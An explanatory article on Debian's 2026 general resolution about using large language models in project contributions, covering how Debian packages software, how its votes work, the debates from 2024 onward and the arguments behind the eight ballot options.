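# Debian's 2026 vote on the use of large language models

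## Debian and how its members decide by vote

In August 2026 the members of Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, voted on whether people may use large language models in their work for the project. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text and code to produce new text and code; the ballot uses the term almost interchangeably with "generative AI". Out of eight proposals, the members chose one that neither endorses nor prohibits such tools. According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), the official page of the vote, the chosen proposal encourages but does not require people to disclose their use of an LLM, and it holds each contributor responsible for what they submit.

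An operating system is the software that starts a computer and runs everything else on it. Debian's members build theirs largely from programs that other people wrote, including the Linux kernel, and make sure these programs install, update and work together. Debian's constitution (Debian, 2022) describes the project as an association of individuals who have made common cause to create such a system. Separate organisations hold its money and property in trust, and joining Debian does not make anyone their employee. Full members are called Debian Developers. They are volunteers who maintain software in Debian or do other work that the project considers worthwhile, and 1,045 of them had the right to vote in August 2026. Many more people send in fixes, translations and bug reports without being members. The word "contributor" covers both groups.

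Under Debian's constitution, nobody has to do any work for the project, and each Developer decides about their own work unless a body with the power to overrule them does so. The Project Leader, whom the Developers elect every year, therefore cannot simply give orders. Members who dislike a decision may decline to carry it out, but they may not actively work against it.

### How a program reaches users

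Debian contributors call the outside project that writes a program its "upstream". The upstream publishes each release as source code, the text programmers write, which a computer translates into a running program. A maintainer, the person or team responsible for that program in Debian, adds the files needed to build and install it there, producing a package. The maintainer signs the package with a personal cryptographic key, which ties the upload to a person, and sends it to Debian's archive.

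A new version of a package first goes into a collection called "unstable". If it passes automatic tests and no serious problems appear for some days, it moves to "testing". From time to time, the project finalizes the contents of testing and publishes them as the next "stable" release, which is meant for everyday use. Other systems, the best known being Ubuntu, build on Debian's packages.

The package hello, which only prints a greeting, is an example of the route. Its maintainer, Vila (2026), uploaded version 2.12.3-1 to unstable on 14 May 2026. A week later, according to Debian's tracking page for the package, *hello*, it had passed its tests on five types of processor and was waiting for a sixth. Users of the stable release still had version 2.10-5, from April 2025. A faulty test in one package can also delay an unrelated one. In the summer of 2026, a faulty test in a small tool for setting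 up servers held back the web browser Chromium until the tool's maintainer, Benencia (2026), corrected it the same day, according to *Debian contributions*.

### What Debian people write and what they receive

The hello package is meant for teaching, and its description calls it "an example of how to do a Debian package". The program comes from the GNU Project, a long-standing free software project. In the May 2026 upload, the compressed upstream archive was 1,189,208 bytes and Debian's own compressed part was 11,032 bytes, so Debian contributors wrote less than one per cent of the package.

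A maintainer's work nonetheless goes into that small part. In the version number 2.10-5, 2.10 is the upstream version and 5 is Debian's revision number. Between March 2015 and April 2025, Vila uploaded five revisions of the same upstream release, and Debian made all the changes between them.

The packaging files all sit in a folder named debian. Debian tells new maintainers that every package must have four files there: control, changelog, copyright and rules. The control file names the maintainer, describes the package and lists the other software it needs. The rules file holds the build instructions. In version 2.10-5 of Debian's hello package, the rules file is 141 bytes long. An older rules file, which Debian also keeps online, has thirteen lines. One command runs a standard helper program that does the whole build, and the rest sets out three exceptions. Larger programs need far more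 than this.

A maintainer who has to change the upstream's code writes a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and their replacements. Patches have their own subfolder, and the packaging tools apply them automatically when unpacking the source, as Debian's *Best Packaging Practices* explains. Maintainers should send any change that is not specific to Debian back to the upstream authors, according to Debian's *Source packages*, a chapter of the project's policy manual. Maintainers also take fixes from upstream. In November 2014 Vila added a patch that repaired the translation of hello's greeting, using a fix that was already in the upstream's code but not yet in a release. The next upstream release made the patch unnecessary, and Vila dropped it in March 2015, according to the package's changelog (Vila 2025).

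The copyright file must list the licences that apply to the code in the package. Compiling this list is slow for a large program with many authors, and the archive's administrators, the ftpmasters, normally reject a package if the list is wrong, according to a packager's account, *Creating, updating and checking debian/copyright semi-automatically* (2016). In May 2026 Vila rewrote hello's copyright file in a standard layout that Debian (2026) defines so that programs can check licences automatically.

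Anyone can file a bug report, everyone can read it, and the maintainer answers in writing or uploads a correction. In April 2025 Vila uploaded a revision with improved tests, then another four days later because the tests relied on a tool that the package had not listed. The changelog includes the bug report's number and a note of thanks to the developer Jochen Sprickerhof.

The vote was mostly about build instructions, patches, copyright files and replies to bug reports. Debian contributors also write the project's websites, documentation and translations, and some software from scratch, such as lintian, a program that checks packages for common mistakes. Three of the eight proposals (Options 1, 4 and 7) explicitly exclude upstream work, and the rules in the others are also addressed to people working on Debian. Even if the strictest proposal had passed, hello's upstream developers could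 still have written the whole program with an LLM, and Debian could still have shipped it.

### Who checks the work

Before uploading a package, a maintainer should at least run lintian on it and carry out the basic tests listed in Debian's *Managing Packages*. A Debian Developer can upload most routine updates without anyone else's approval. Newcomers cannot upload on their own, so they look for a sponsor, an established developer who, by Debian's definition, helps maintainers upload packages "after checking their contents". Debian advises people who want to package a program to find a sponsor who will work on it with them. Sponsorship provides a check on quality and is the usual way newcomers learn packaging, but it takes up volunteers' time.

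The ftpmasters look at packages that are new to the archive, and the security team reads patches for the stable release. *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that reviewers judge the work from the diff, a line-by-line record of what changed.

### The founding documents

Debian makes its promises to the outside world in its Social Contract, which it first ratified in July 1997 after a month of discussion by email. The current text, from Debian (2022), has five points. Debian will remain entirely free software. It will give back to the free software community, for example by sending bug fixes to upstream authors. It will not hide problems, so its bug database stays open to the public. Its priorities are its users and free software. Finally, it keeps separate areas of its archive for some programs that do not meet its standards of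 freedom, but does not count them as part of the system.

"Free" in these sentences is about permission and has little to do with price. The Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG), which are part of the Social Contract, give nine tests for whether a program is free, and a tenth point that names three free licences as examples. Most of the tests concern the program's licence, the terms on which the author lets others use the work. The licence must let anyone pass the program on, including for money. It must let people modify the program and distribute the modified version under the same terms. It may not exclude any person, group or field of use, so a licence that forbids commercial use or genetic research fails. The program must also come with its source code. Bruce Perens, who drafted the guidelines, later removed the references to Debian and published them as the Open Source Definition,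 which is used well beyond Debian.

The tests assume that someone holds the rights to a work and can license it. The guidelines date from 1997 and contain nothing about machine-generated text or code.

### General resolutions

The people who do the work make most of Debian's decisions. To decide something together, members hold a general resolution, a vote of all Debian Developers under the project's constitution. They can use it to recall the Project Leader, overrule other bodies, amend the constitution or issue statements in Debian's name.

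Any Developer may propose a resolution, and it goes forward once enough other Developers support putting it to a vote. The constitution calls these supporters sponsors and the vote page calls them seconds; the second word avoids confusion with the sponsors who upload packages. For a project with *n* Developers, the number of seconds required is

$$K = \min\left(5,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{n}\right).$$

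With 1,045 Developers, the square-root term is about 16.2, which is above five, so five Developers were enough to second a proposal. The Project Leader can propose a text without seconds, and so can the Technical Committee, a group of up to eight Developers that settles technical disputes.

After the first text is submitted, any other Developer can add a competing one on the same conditions, which is how a single vote came to have eight options. The discussion lasts two to three weeks, and the Project Leader may lengthen or shorten those limits by up to a week. Voting is by email and normally takes two weeks. Voters rank the options instead of picking one, and every ballot also includes "None of the above", which a proposal must beat to win. Afterwards, the Project Secretary publishes the ballots without the voters' names.

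Seconding a text means saying that it deserves a place on the ballot, and Developers often second several rival texts. In the LLM vote, Lucas Nussbaum proposed Option 2 and seconded Options 5 and 6, while Ian Jackson proposed Option 3 and seconded Options 1 and 8.

The majority a resolution needs depends on what it would change. The constitution names the Social Contract and the DFSG as Foundation Documents, critical to the project's mission. The Developers can replace their text only by a three-to-one majority, meaning that three members must prefer the change for every one who prefers "None of the above". Option 1 was the only proposal that needed this majority, because it would have added a ban on LLM contributions to the Social Contract as a sixth point. Removing the ban later would have required the same majority.

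Everything else on the ballot needed only a simple majority. Section 4.1(5) of the constitution lets the Developers issue nontechnical policies and "position statements about issues of the day", and the winning proposal, Option 5, invokes that section. Its text adds that the project's position may evolve without another general resolution. Option 3 also needed only a simple majority, even though it would have added binding rules to Debian's codes of conduct, with disciplinary action for breaking them.

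### What an LLM does for a packager

Packagers' uses of LLMs in 2026 differ mainly in how much the tool does before a person looks at the result. The tool does least in completion, where the editor suggests the rest of the line or the next few lines as the packager types, and the packager accepts the suggestion with a keystroke. Option 4 mentions completion in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, as something people may use without realising that it relies on a generative model.

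A packager can also ask a model questions in a chat window, such as what a build error means or whether a patch contains a mistake. The same tools can draft prose, so a model may write replies to bug reports and messages to mailing lists as well as build files.

An agent is a program on the packager's own machine that passes a task to a model and then carries out the steps the model chooses. It can open and edit files, run commands, read the output and record the changes in the package's history. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. When a new upstream release comes out, an agent can fetch it, try each of Debian's old patches against it, drop those that upstream has adopted, build the package, try to fix any errors and write the changelog entry. The packager may follow every step or look only at the end. The model usually runs on a company's servers, so the contents of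 the files the agent reads leave the packager's machine, which is why several of the proposals have clauses about confidential material.

Benencia's log from July 2026 shows the everyday work involved. Benencia writes that most of it was done with the help of LLMs, but does not identify which items. An empty line in the settings file of foremost, a program for recovering lost files, made the program read memory it should not have. Benencia fixed this and added a test in which foremost has to find a hidden web page. For pudb, a tool for finding errors in Python programs, Benencia closed a bug report that had been open since December 2014. The cause was a command-line option with no help text, and the upstream project accepted the fix on 12 July. Benencia also brought packaging files up to current standards, removed libraries that a program no longer needed, and asked for the removal of obsolete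 packages.

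## How the question came to a vote, 2024 to August 2026

### Vaz's question, May 2024

On 2 May 2024 Tiago Bortoletto Vaz asked the project, on Debian's general mailing list, to take a position on AI-generated content. Gentoo, another volunteer-made Linux system, had banned such content the month before. In *A policy on use of AI-generated content in Debian*, Vaz (2024) shared Gentoo's worries about copyright, quality and ethics but did not propose a text. Vaz wanted to hear people's views first, and planned to take the matter to the voting list only if they moved towards agreement.

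Debian did not adopt a policy on AI contributions in 2024. *Debian dismisses AI-contributions policy* (Brockmeier, 2024) describes the discussion for LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. Ansgar Burchardt called generative AI "just another tool" and compared it with Tor, an anonymity network that Debian ships although people can use it to break the law. Charles Plessy would probably have voted for a resolution against using commercial AI to write packaging, but he did not object to models trained on work whose owners had agreed to it. Russ Allbery thought most of the output was garbage and worried about how much of it there could be, but he saw no need for a policy. He argued that a ban would be unenforceable and that Debian does not tell people what tools to use on their own machines. He also thought any copyright problems would arrive through upstream code as well, regardless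 of Debian's rules for its own contributors. If Debian received a lot of poor contributions, he said, people could already complain and ask for them to stop.

Vaz, an application manager (one of the Developers who assess candidates for membership), had a reason for urgency that the others lacked. Vaz believed that AI output was already turning up in applications and in submissions to DebConf, the project's conference, but could not prove it and would not have named anyone in public even with proof. Jose-Luis Rivas replied that people without this information could hardly share the urgency. Sam Hartman, speaking from an application manager's point of view, said that a candidate who secretly relied on an LLM for more than looking things up would have broken the assessor's trust, and that nobody needed a policy to see that.

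During the exchange Vaz came to think that a statement would suit Debian better than a policy, and compared it to the project's diversity statement, which is obvious to some readers but useful to others. On 8 May Vaz wrote that the project was far from consensus and hoped the debate would return when people understood the consequences better.

### Are the models themselves free software?

The next attempt at a vote, in April 2025, was on a different question, whether Debian may distribute AI models as part of its system. A trained model is a file of numbers computed from a large body of data. If its makers publish the file under a free licence but keep the data private, anyone may copy and alter the numbers, but nobody else can retrain the model from the start. The DFSG require source code, but what counts as a model's source is debatable.

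Mo Zhou proposed a resolution on 21 April 2025. Under its terms, as given on Debian's page for the resolution, a model released without its original training data or training program would not meet the DFSG, even if its licence did, so it could not enter "main", the section of the archive that makes up Debian proper. The text did not settle whether such a model could go into "non-free", one of the separate areas for software that fails the guidelines. Zhou praised the companies and researchers who release models under permissive licences and thanked them for a costly gift, but held that the DFSG set a higher standard.

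Eight Developers seconded the resolution, and Zhou then withdrew it. Debian's page records the withdrawal but gives no reason. *Re: General Resolution: Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), a message sympathetic to the proposal, described the cost and difficulty of hosting raw training data, which can be enormous, as one of the main arguments against it. It is unclear how much this problem influenced Zhou's decision. The message also cited Debian's part in getting the makers of Qt, a widely used programming library, to change its licence in 2000 as evidence that a volunteer project can win such battles.

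Zhou's text did not cover the use of LLMs to write packages, but a counter-proposal drafted by Thorsten Glaser did. Under its last version, dated May 2025, anything made with a model could be no freer than the model itself, so a patch written with the help of a proprietary model would have been unfit for main. This tied the use of LLMs to the question Zhou had raised. Glaser brought the text back nine months later.

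Five of Zhou's eight supporters also seconded proposals in 2026, but they did not all take the same side. Christian Kastner, Timo Röhling, Matthias Urlichs and Gunnar Wolf seconded proposals that leave contributors free to use LLMs, while Andrea Pappacoda seconded one that would reject LLMs as far as practical. A Developer could want strict rules for the models Debian distributes and still not mind a colleague using one to fix a build file.

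### January and February 2026

By early 2026 the arguments were less polite. On 13 January, in a thread about a technical detail of package uploads, Ian Jackson called generative AI an environmental disaster, a theft from creators and a scam, among other things. Lucas Nussbaum replied that anyone who wanted to ban AI-assisted contributions should propose an official policy. Jackson (2026), in *"AI" is fractally terrible and should be beyond our pale*, asked why Debian should need a policy against using a "criminal conspiracy" when Debian was one of its victims. Jackson wrote that the companies behind the tools were also knocking out Salsa, Debian's code-hosting site, with scrapers, programs that copy websites in bulk. Jackson also accused Nussbaum of allying with "shysters". Whitton (2026), in a reply under the same title, probably agreed with Jackson about the harms but asked Jackson to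 step back, because the anger "should not be directed at Lucas".

A second dispute concerned Debian's own tool for reviewing new packages. Packages that are new to the archive wait in a queue until someone has checked their licences. At the start of 2026 a new group, the DFSG, Licensing & New Packages Team, became independent of the ftpmasters and took charge of this queue. LWN's *Debian DFSG Team announces new dashboard and queue processes* reported that the team's first goal was to shorten the queue. The team built a dashboard, Debian's *DFSG NEW Queue*, where reviewers leave public notes, and promised there that every rejection would cite the rule a package had broken. By mid-February Developers were arguing under the subject line "DFSG-new-queue is AI-generated". The dispute was awkward because the dashboard was an official tool meant to make licence review more trustworthy.

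In the same month, Pierre-Elliott Bécue started a thread about AI-generated content within Debian, and Glaser answered with another whose title expressed disbelief that a discussion was needed at all (Debian, 2026).

### Nussbaum's draft

On 18 February Nussbaum sent the voting list a draft resolution to allow AI-assisted contributions. *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (GR stands for "general resolution") cited "recent discussions" as the reason for the draft but didn't specify which ones. The dispute over the queue tool had begun at least three days earlier, and when Glaser joined the debate on the draft, the subject line still included the name of the earlier thread. The tool was therefore probably part of the background, but there is no proof that it prompted the draft.

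The draft allowed contributions written partly or wholly by an LLM on seven conditions:

- The terms of the AI tool must not restrict what Debian can do with its output.
- Contributors should check the licence of any existing work that turns up in the output, and credit its owners.
- They take full responsibility for what they submit, and should understand it.
- They should disclose the tool if a significant part of the work came from it unedited.
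- They should discuss bulk or automated changes beforehand.
- They should label AI-generated text in mailing lists and bug reports, so that people who want to avoid it can.
- They must not give non-public information to AI tools.

Much of the wording came from the rules of the Linux Foundation, the Linux system Fedora and the plotting library Matplotlib. Nussbaum disclosed using AI tools to improve the text. An AI tool had also suggested the last condition, on confidential material. That condition was narrowed somewhat but was still in the proposal on the August ballot.

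Nussbaum planned to wait a couple of days for comments and then submit the text formally. By the end of the month, 29 people had commented in 67 messages, according to the voting list's archive (Debian 2026). Most of the messages quoted below are titled *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*.

The earliest objection was to the timing. Lieberman-Berg (2026) urged Nussbaum not to go ahead, arguing that a general resolution is for when a decision is ready, and the whole free software world was still debating the question. He thought a vote at that point would be "extremely divisive -- even schismatic", and that Debian was better off talking. Zacchiroli (2026), a computer science professor who later offered detailed corrections, also thought it was too soon. Bécue (2026) was unsettled by the speed, which left little time for contributors who are not Debian Developers to comment.

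Nussbaum disagreed with the call to wait. In the 19 February reply to Lieberman-Berg, Nussbaum (2026) listed seven organisations and projects that already had policies or guidelines, among them the Apache Software Foundation, Fedora and Mozilla's Firefox, and argued that Debian could decide too. Nussbaum's other reason was that many people had tried AI tools, found them useful and were probably already using them for Debian work, but expressed support only in private because a group of people who vehemently reject AI "attacks people that admit using it".

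Outsiders could not check the claim about silent users, because those users had not spoken up. The January exchange does show one Developer being harshly criticized by a colleague whose allies thought the tone had gone too far. If Nussbaum was right, the mailing lists gave a poor picture of what members thought, and a vote with published ballots that carry no names would improve it where more discussion on the lists would not. This is a better argument for voting than the example of other projects, which could also have been a reason to wait and see how their rules worked out.

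Nussbaum replied that arguments about AI, like those about politics or text editors, were interesting and exhausting but unlikely to change anyone's core opinions. Nussbaum thought Debian people should agree to disagree about AI in general and work out how to cooperate anyway, and did not want anyone to leave the project over it.

Sean Whitton agreed that it was probably time to look for such a truce, but did not understand why Nussbaum wanted to set aside the particular technology, since sceptics object precisely to how companies make LLMs and to the consequences of using them. Mahinovs (2026) replied that talk of LLMs was already out of date, because products like Claude combine several models with other software, and that Debian should instead make rules about the output (code, patches, tests and documentation).

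Some people objected to the substance of the draft, which more time would not have fixed. Vernon (2026) wrote that it minimised the ethical issues, that the companies were behaving unethically and trying to make everyone else complicit, and that Debian should take a clear stand against generative AI and encourage other projects to do the same. On 26 February Glaser (2026) resubmitted the counter-proposal from 2025, with a note that defenders of AI were not welcome to respond. Ansgar (2026) replied that, because the counter-proposal covered any work made with a model, it would expel the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter and the compiler project LLVM, along with everything that depends on them. Ansgar asked who would maintain all that, or whether the plan was to shut Debian down. Glaser had already admitted to having little time or energy for the matter. The ban that Glaser seconded in July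 does not cover upstream code, so Ansgar's objection does not apply to it.

### Why the draft stopped

Nussbaum had still not submitted the draft by 3 March. In a message that day, quoted in Simon Richter (2026), Nussbaum separated direct contributions to Debian from other questions about AI, and explained that the draft dealt with direct contributions "because that's what was attacked". The draft was partly meant to give people who used the tools some official protection. Richter replied that Debian needed rules before problems arose, because its only responses to a bad upload were heavy-handed, and that "I can use this technology in a responsible way" was not a policy.

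The draft went no further that spring, most likely because of the complaints about timing. Nussbaum had written it as a compromise, and a compromise is much less useful if people in the middle do not want to vote. Zacchiroli agreed with most of the draft but still thought it premature. Bécue also complained about the process.

The text improved during the wait. Zacchiroli had pointed out that the heading "Legal Compatibility" seemed to refer to the licence of the output, when the condition was about the terms of the tool. The heading on the August ballot is "Tooling Legal Compatibility". Zacchiroli had also found the licensing condition too strong, because it implied a check every time someone used a tool, which nobody would do. The later version, which Zacchiroli seconded, drops the demand for notices and credits and asks contributors to verify that they have the right to submit any third-party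 material.

### July: a formal proposal

On 22 July 2026 Matthias Geiger, with Jesse Rhodes, submitted a resolution to ban LLM contributions, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Developers Debate Ban on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026). The official discussion period began the next day.

Geiger's rationale mentions no event since March. Its concerns are copyright, quality, the training of newcomers and the conduct of AI companies, most of which had been in circulation since Vaz's 2024 message. The difference in July was procedural. Nussbaum had circulated a draft for comment, so opponents of a vote could hope to talk Nussbaum out of it. Geiger submitted a formal text, and eight Developers seconded it, three more than the constitution requires. After that, people who thought a vote premature could no longer prevent one by objecting. They could rank "None of the above" first, or write an alternative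 they preferred and find five Developers to second it before the discussion closed.

Nussbaum's revised text became Option 2. Jackson, whom Nussbaum had told in January to propose a policy, proposed Option 3, and Bécue, who had been unsettled by the haste in February, proposed Option 4. Four proposals were competing when Open Source For You's *Debian Eyes Project-Wide Rules For LLM Contributions* reported on the discussion in its first days. The discussion period was extended and ended on 13 August. Voting opened two days later with eight proposals on the ballot, as Linuxiac's *Debian Opens Vote on the Future of AI-Assisted Contributions* noted.

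| Option | Title on the ballot | Proposer | Seconds | Other options the proposer seconded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No LLM contributions to Debian via Social Contract | Matthias Geiger | 8 | 3, 8 |
| 2 | Allow AI-Assisted Contributions with conditions | Lucas Nussbaum | 9 | 5, 6 |
| 3 | Reject LLMs as far as practical, update Code of Conduct | Ian Jackson | 9 | 1, 8 |
| 4 | Accept AI contributions for Debian specific work | Pierre-Elliott Bécue | 7 | 1 |
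| 5 | Responsible Use of Generative AI | Marc Haber | 11 | none |
| 6 | A cautious approach to generative AI | Tobias Frost | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | Debian is created by humans | Gard Spreemann | 9 | none |
| 8 | Avoid the use of LLM: climate destruction is a deal breaker | Holger Levsen | 17 | 4, 7 |

The proposers borrowed wording from one another. Option 7 acknowledges that the wording of Option 1 influenced it. Option 8 shares five nearly identical paragraphs with Option 6, including the one that encourages contributors to avoid LLMs where practical. The opening paragraph of Option 5, which won, is identical to that of Nussbaum's February draft, which many people had thought premature. Haber reused that paragraph five months later, including the clause that lets Debian's position change without another general resolution.

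### Who seconded what

Debian's vote page lists 76 seconds for the eight texts, from 49 people. Nineteen of them seconded two or more texts, and six of the eight proposers seconded at least one competing text.

Some of these combinations amount to support for a general direction. Antoine Le Gonidec seconded Options 1, 3, 7 and 8, all of which ban or discourage LLM contributions. Nussbaum seconded Options 5 and 6, which is only a little harder to explain. Option 6 encourages people to avoid generative AI but leaves the choice to them.

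Bécue wrote Option 4, which calls a ban "counter-productive and unenforceable", but also seconded the ban. Johannes Schauer Marin Rodrigues seconded Option 4, the ban and Option 7. Andreas Tille seconded Option 2, which allows AI-assisted contributions, and Option 8, which calls the climate damage from LLMs a deal-breaker. Nobody can want all of these adopted at once, but a second only helps a text onto the ballot, so the number of seconds is a poor guide to a proposal's support. Option 8 had the most seconds, with 17, and lost to Option 5, which had 11.

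Two of the people who had argued in 2024 were among the seconders. Vaz, who had asked then about following Gentoo, seconded Options 3, 4 and 7 but not the ban. Allbery, who had opposed a ban, seconded Options 4, 6 and 7. Option 7 would keep LLM output out of direct contributions, but it would still let people consult an LLM while they work. That fits Allbery's earlier point that Debian does not make rules about the tools people use on their own machines.

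Voters had eight long texts to rank, some of which differed by a few sentences, and the project had to issue a corrected ballot to fix the numbering and wording. A comparison of the options on Debian's website (2026) showed the texts side by side and included an interactive page for ranking them. Voting ran from 15 to 28 August.

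## The proposals to ban LLM contributions

Only Options 1 and 7 would have banned LLM-written packaging across the whole Debian project. Matthias Geiger's Option 1 covered anything written "with the use or assistance" of an LLM. Gard Spreemann's Option 7, "Debian is created by humans", covered only the text or code a model produces, so a packager could still have asked a model for advice. Neither ban would have applied to upstream code.

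### What Option 1 would have added to the Social Contract

Geiger drew on earlier debates at the desktop project GNOME and the code-hosting site Codeberg, and on Gentoo's ban, which prompted Vaz's question in 2024. Gentoo's *Project:Council/AI policy* (2024) "expressly" forbids content created with the assistance of language-processing AI tools, and Geiger's preamble has almost the same wording. Option 1 covers source packages, Debian's own software, its websites, documentation and translations, and official communication. It exempts AI-related software, upstream projects that use LLMs, and patches and security fixes from upstream.

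Only one paragraph of the proposal would have gone into the Social Contract, and it is less precise than the rest. Its list of direct contributions ends in "etc.". It also provides that other categories, such as upstream projects written with LLM help, "may be included at a later date". This could mean either that the ban may later cover them or that Debian may later accept them. The first reading is more likely because the sentence follows the definition of what the ban covers. The exemptions for AI-related software and upstream security fixes appear only in the preamble. If members had later disagreed about either point, they would have needed a three-to-one majority to correct the wording.

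Geiger believed that LLM contributions already conflicted with Debian's documents and wanted the new paragraph "to remove all doubt". None of the Social Contract's five existing points concerns the tools contributors use. *Programming and GR 2026 002* (2026), a Debian voter's review of the ballot, calls an amendment to the Social Contract probably the best way to ban LLM contributions, but objects that Option 1 disregards future models without today's problems. Gentoo's council can revisit its own ban if someone makes the case for a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns, but Option 1 has no such provision. It would have banned even contributions made with a model trained entirely on work whose owners had agreed, which Charles Plessy had been willing to accept in 2024.

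### Geiger's case for a ban

Geiger begins by arguing that people choose Debian because it is reliable, and associates widespread LLM use with the industry's "move fast, and break things" attitude. Debian's vote page gives four more specific concerns, and Geiger connects each to something Debian already requires or promises.

Geiger argues that Debian should reject LLM output for the same reason it rejects human work whose licensing is unclear. Debian's rules require clear licensing, and it is unclear whether anyone can hold copyright in LLM output or whether the licences of the training data affect it. This argument does not require proof that any particular output infringes copyright.

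On quality, Geiger expects a model to mix old and new packaging conventions because it has learned from both, producing broken watch files (which tell Debian's tools where to find new upstream releases) and "imaginary copyright". Geiger also writes that a model can never know whether its output is correct, because it only produces likely combinations of its training data. This claim was out of date by July 2026, because developers also train models by running the code they write and rewarding what works, and an agent can build a package and read the errors. Part of the concern remains, because a package can build successfully with an incorrect copyright file.

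Geiger concedes that experienced packagers may get some limited use out of LLMs, and that quality might not matter so much if Debian consisted only of experts who never left. But Debian depends on newcomers, and in Geiger's view, those who submit LLM output wear out their reviewers without learning enough to replace them.

The last concern is ethical. AI companies' scrapers have made parts of Debian's infrastructure unreachable, and training uses enormous resources. Geiger accepts that a single session with an LLM does little direct damage, but argues that such sessions are possible only because of the companies' scraping and training.

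These concerns do not all justify a ban as broad as Option 1. The copyright and quality concerns are about text that ends up in Debian. If a packager asks a model what an error means and then writes the fix, no machine-written text goes into the package. The concern about newcomers also applies to asking for explanations, since someone can avoid learning by asking a model for every answer. The ethical objection covers every use. The community and ethical arguments are therefore the main justification for the words "use or assistance", and someone who accepted only the copyright and quality arguments could have been satisfied with Option 7.

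Geiger expected people to ask how Debian would enforce a ban, and answered that the ban was "a statement of intent by the Debian community", whose members would follow it in good faith. In 2024 Allbery had similarly said of Gentoo's approach that an unenforceable rule makes a poor policy but might work as a position statement. Geiger, however, put the statement of intent into one of the documents that are hardest for Debian to change.

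One reason Debian might trust its members to obey a ban but not to use LLMs carefully is that an honest beginner will follow a rule but may not recognise a wrong copyright file. Richter, who later seconded Option 1, had argued in March that supervising a model takes someone who could do the task alone and can also repeatedly judge the result. Richter agreed that some Developers can do this, but said Debian cannot assume it of everyone who wants to contribute. Debian would have to vet people more strictly before letting them upload, which makes joining harder, or have other Developers approve every contribution, which uses up the time saved.

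That is a good argument for treating newcomers and experienced packagers differently, but Option 1 treats them alike. In *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, Hertzog (2026) also thought a ban would hurt recruitment. Hertzog, a Debian developer since 1998, would make LLMs disappear if that were possible, but expects part of the next generation to learn packaging with their help. Hertzog wrote that some current members would probably stop contributing under a ban, and that others would probably leave if Debian accepted LLMs. Hertzog ranked both bans below "None of the above" and hoped that individual maintainers could still refuse LLM work in their own packages.

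### Option 7 and the argument from asymmetry

Spreemann also starts from Debian's stability, but attributes much of it to contributors understanding and trusting one another's work and respecting one another's time. Spreemann argues that generative AI creates extra work because its output raises practical, legal and ethical questions that someone must deal with. The person using the tool saves time, while other people often do the extra work. Spreemann expects this asymmetry to erode the trust that Debian depends on.

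Suppose a newcomer has a model write a long patch in five minutes and a sponsor needs an hour to read it. A patch written by hand takes as long to read, but writing it also takes time, which limits how many arrive. Someone who writes a patch by hand can also usually explain why each line is there. The sponsor spends more time than the newcomer even if the model's patch is correct, because the sponsor has to read it to find out. Better models would therefore weaken Spreemann's argument less than Geiger's argument about quality.

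The asymmetry also explains why Option 7 permits contributors to use generative AI to "explore, research, analyze, critique". A packager who asks a model for an analysis has to judge its quality personally, and nobody else has to read it. Option 7 also states that the resulting work must still comply with the DFSG and the Social Contract.

The argument applies less well to routine updates uploaded by Debian Developers, because no reviewer has to read them. Any burden falls on users or the package's next maintainer, and only if something is wrong with the update. Spreemann also lists ecological concerns among the burdens, but allowing consultation does not address these, because a model uses electricity to answer questions as well as to write patches.

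A supporter of allowing LLMs can reply that contributors should check the output before submitting it, as Options 2, 4 and 5 expect. If everyone did, most of the asymmetry would disappear, so Spreemann's case depends on how often people skip the checking or do it badly.

Option 7's rule is one sentence: "we disallow the output of generative AI as direct contributions to Debian". It does not amend a founding document, cite a section of the constitution or set a penalty, and a later simple majority could have repealed it.

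Option 7 is broader than Option 1 in one respect. Spreemann's list of direct contributions includes messages, bug reports and patches sent to Debian's bug tracker, Salsa and the mailing lists. Geiger lists only official communication, although the list is not meant to be complete. Option 7 would clearly have barred a user from submitting an LLM-written bug report, but it is unclear whether Option 1 would have.

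### Upstream code

Most of the code in Debian comes from upstream, so LLM-written code would have kept arriving under either ban. In a social media post two days after voting closed, Eve (2026) wrote that a different result "would not have kept AI out of Debian" and asked whether distributions that reject LLMs would make their own version of the Linux kernel, which already contains LLM code, or check every package for such code. A commenter in *LLM Usage in Debian* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, asked whether nearly every package in Debian was an upstream project anyway.

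The exemption would have treated similar work differently depending on who did it. The maintainers of the kernel's long-term versions use LLM-based tools to resolve conflicts when they copy fixes into older releases, according to a February message to Debian's voting list. Debian maintainers similarly adapt upstream fixes to the older versions in stable. Under either ban, Debian could have shipped a fix that a kernel maintainer had adapted with an LLM, but a Debian maintainer adapting the same fix could not have used an LLM's version.

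Supporters reply that Debian should make rules for what it controls. Richter wrote that direct contributions are the only thing Debian can influence directly. With upstream projects, it can set a good example or take "the nuclear option" of refusing to package a program and explaining why. A ban that included upstream code would have removed the kernel and much else, an objection Ansgar had raised to Glaser's counter-proposal. Gentoo also exempts upstream code, and the compiler project GCC exempts code it imports from elsewhere.

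This reply works well for the arguments about people. Debian's reviewers get tired and its newcomers fail to learn regardless of what the kernel developers do. The asymmetry between contributors is also mostly internal to Debian, so Spreemann can exempt upstream code without contradiction.

Banning only direct contributions works less well for copyright concerns. Geiger argues that the DFSG require absolute clarity about licences and that LLM output deserves no special exception, but the DFSG also apply to upstream code. If unclear status is enough to exclude an LLM-written build file, it should also exclude an LLM-written part of the kernel. Allbery had expected upstream code to be the larger part of the problem, and doubted that Debian could detect which upstreams were using AI. The ban would have kept Debian from adding to the problem, but most of the code with unclear status would have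 remained.

### Advice and output

In February, when Nussbaum's draft was the only text, Sean Whitton had asked for a distinction between kinds of LLM use. His list ran from searching and reviewing code, through prototypes and "fancy search-and-replace refactorings" (reorganising code without changing what it does), to writing production code. He thought some members might want to allow the first uses but not the last. Nussbaum doubted that this would work in practice, because he thought all the problems of AI-assisted coding arise as soon as a change adds lines to a file.

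Whitton later seconded Option 7, but its wording is closer to Nussbaum's test than to Whitton's list. Whitton had suggested that a refactoring done by an LLM is "not really generating code", but Option 7 would apparently have barred the lines it adds because a model produced them.

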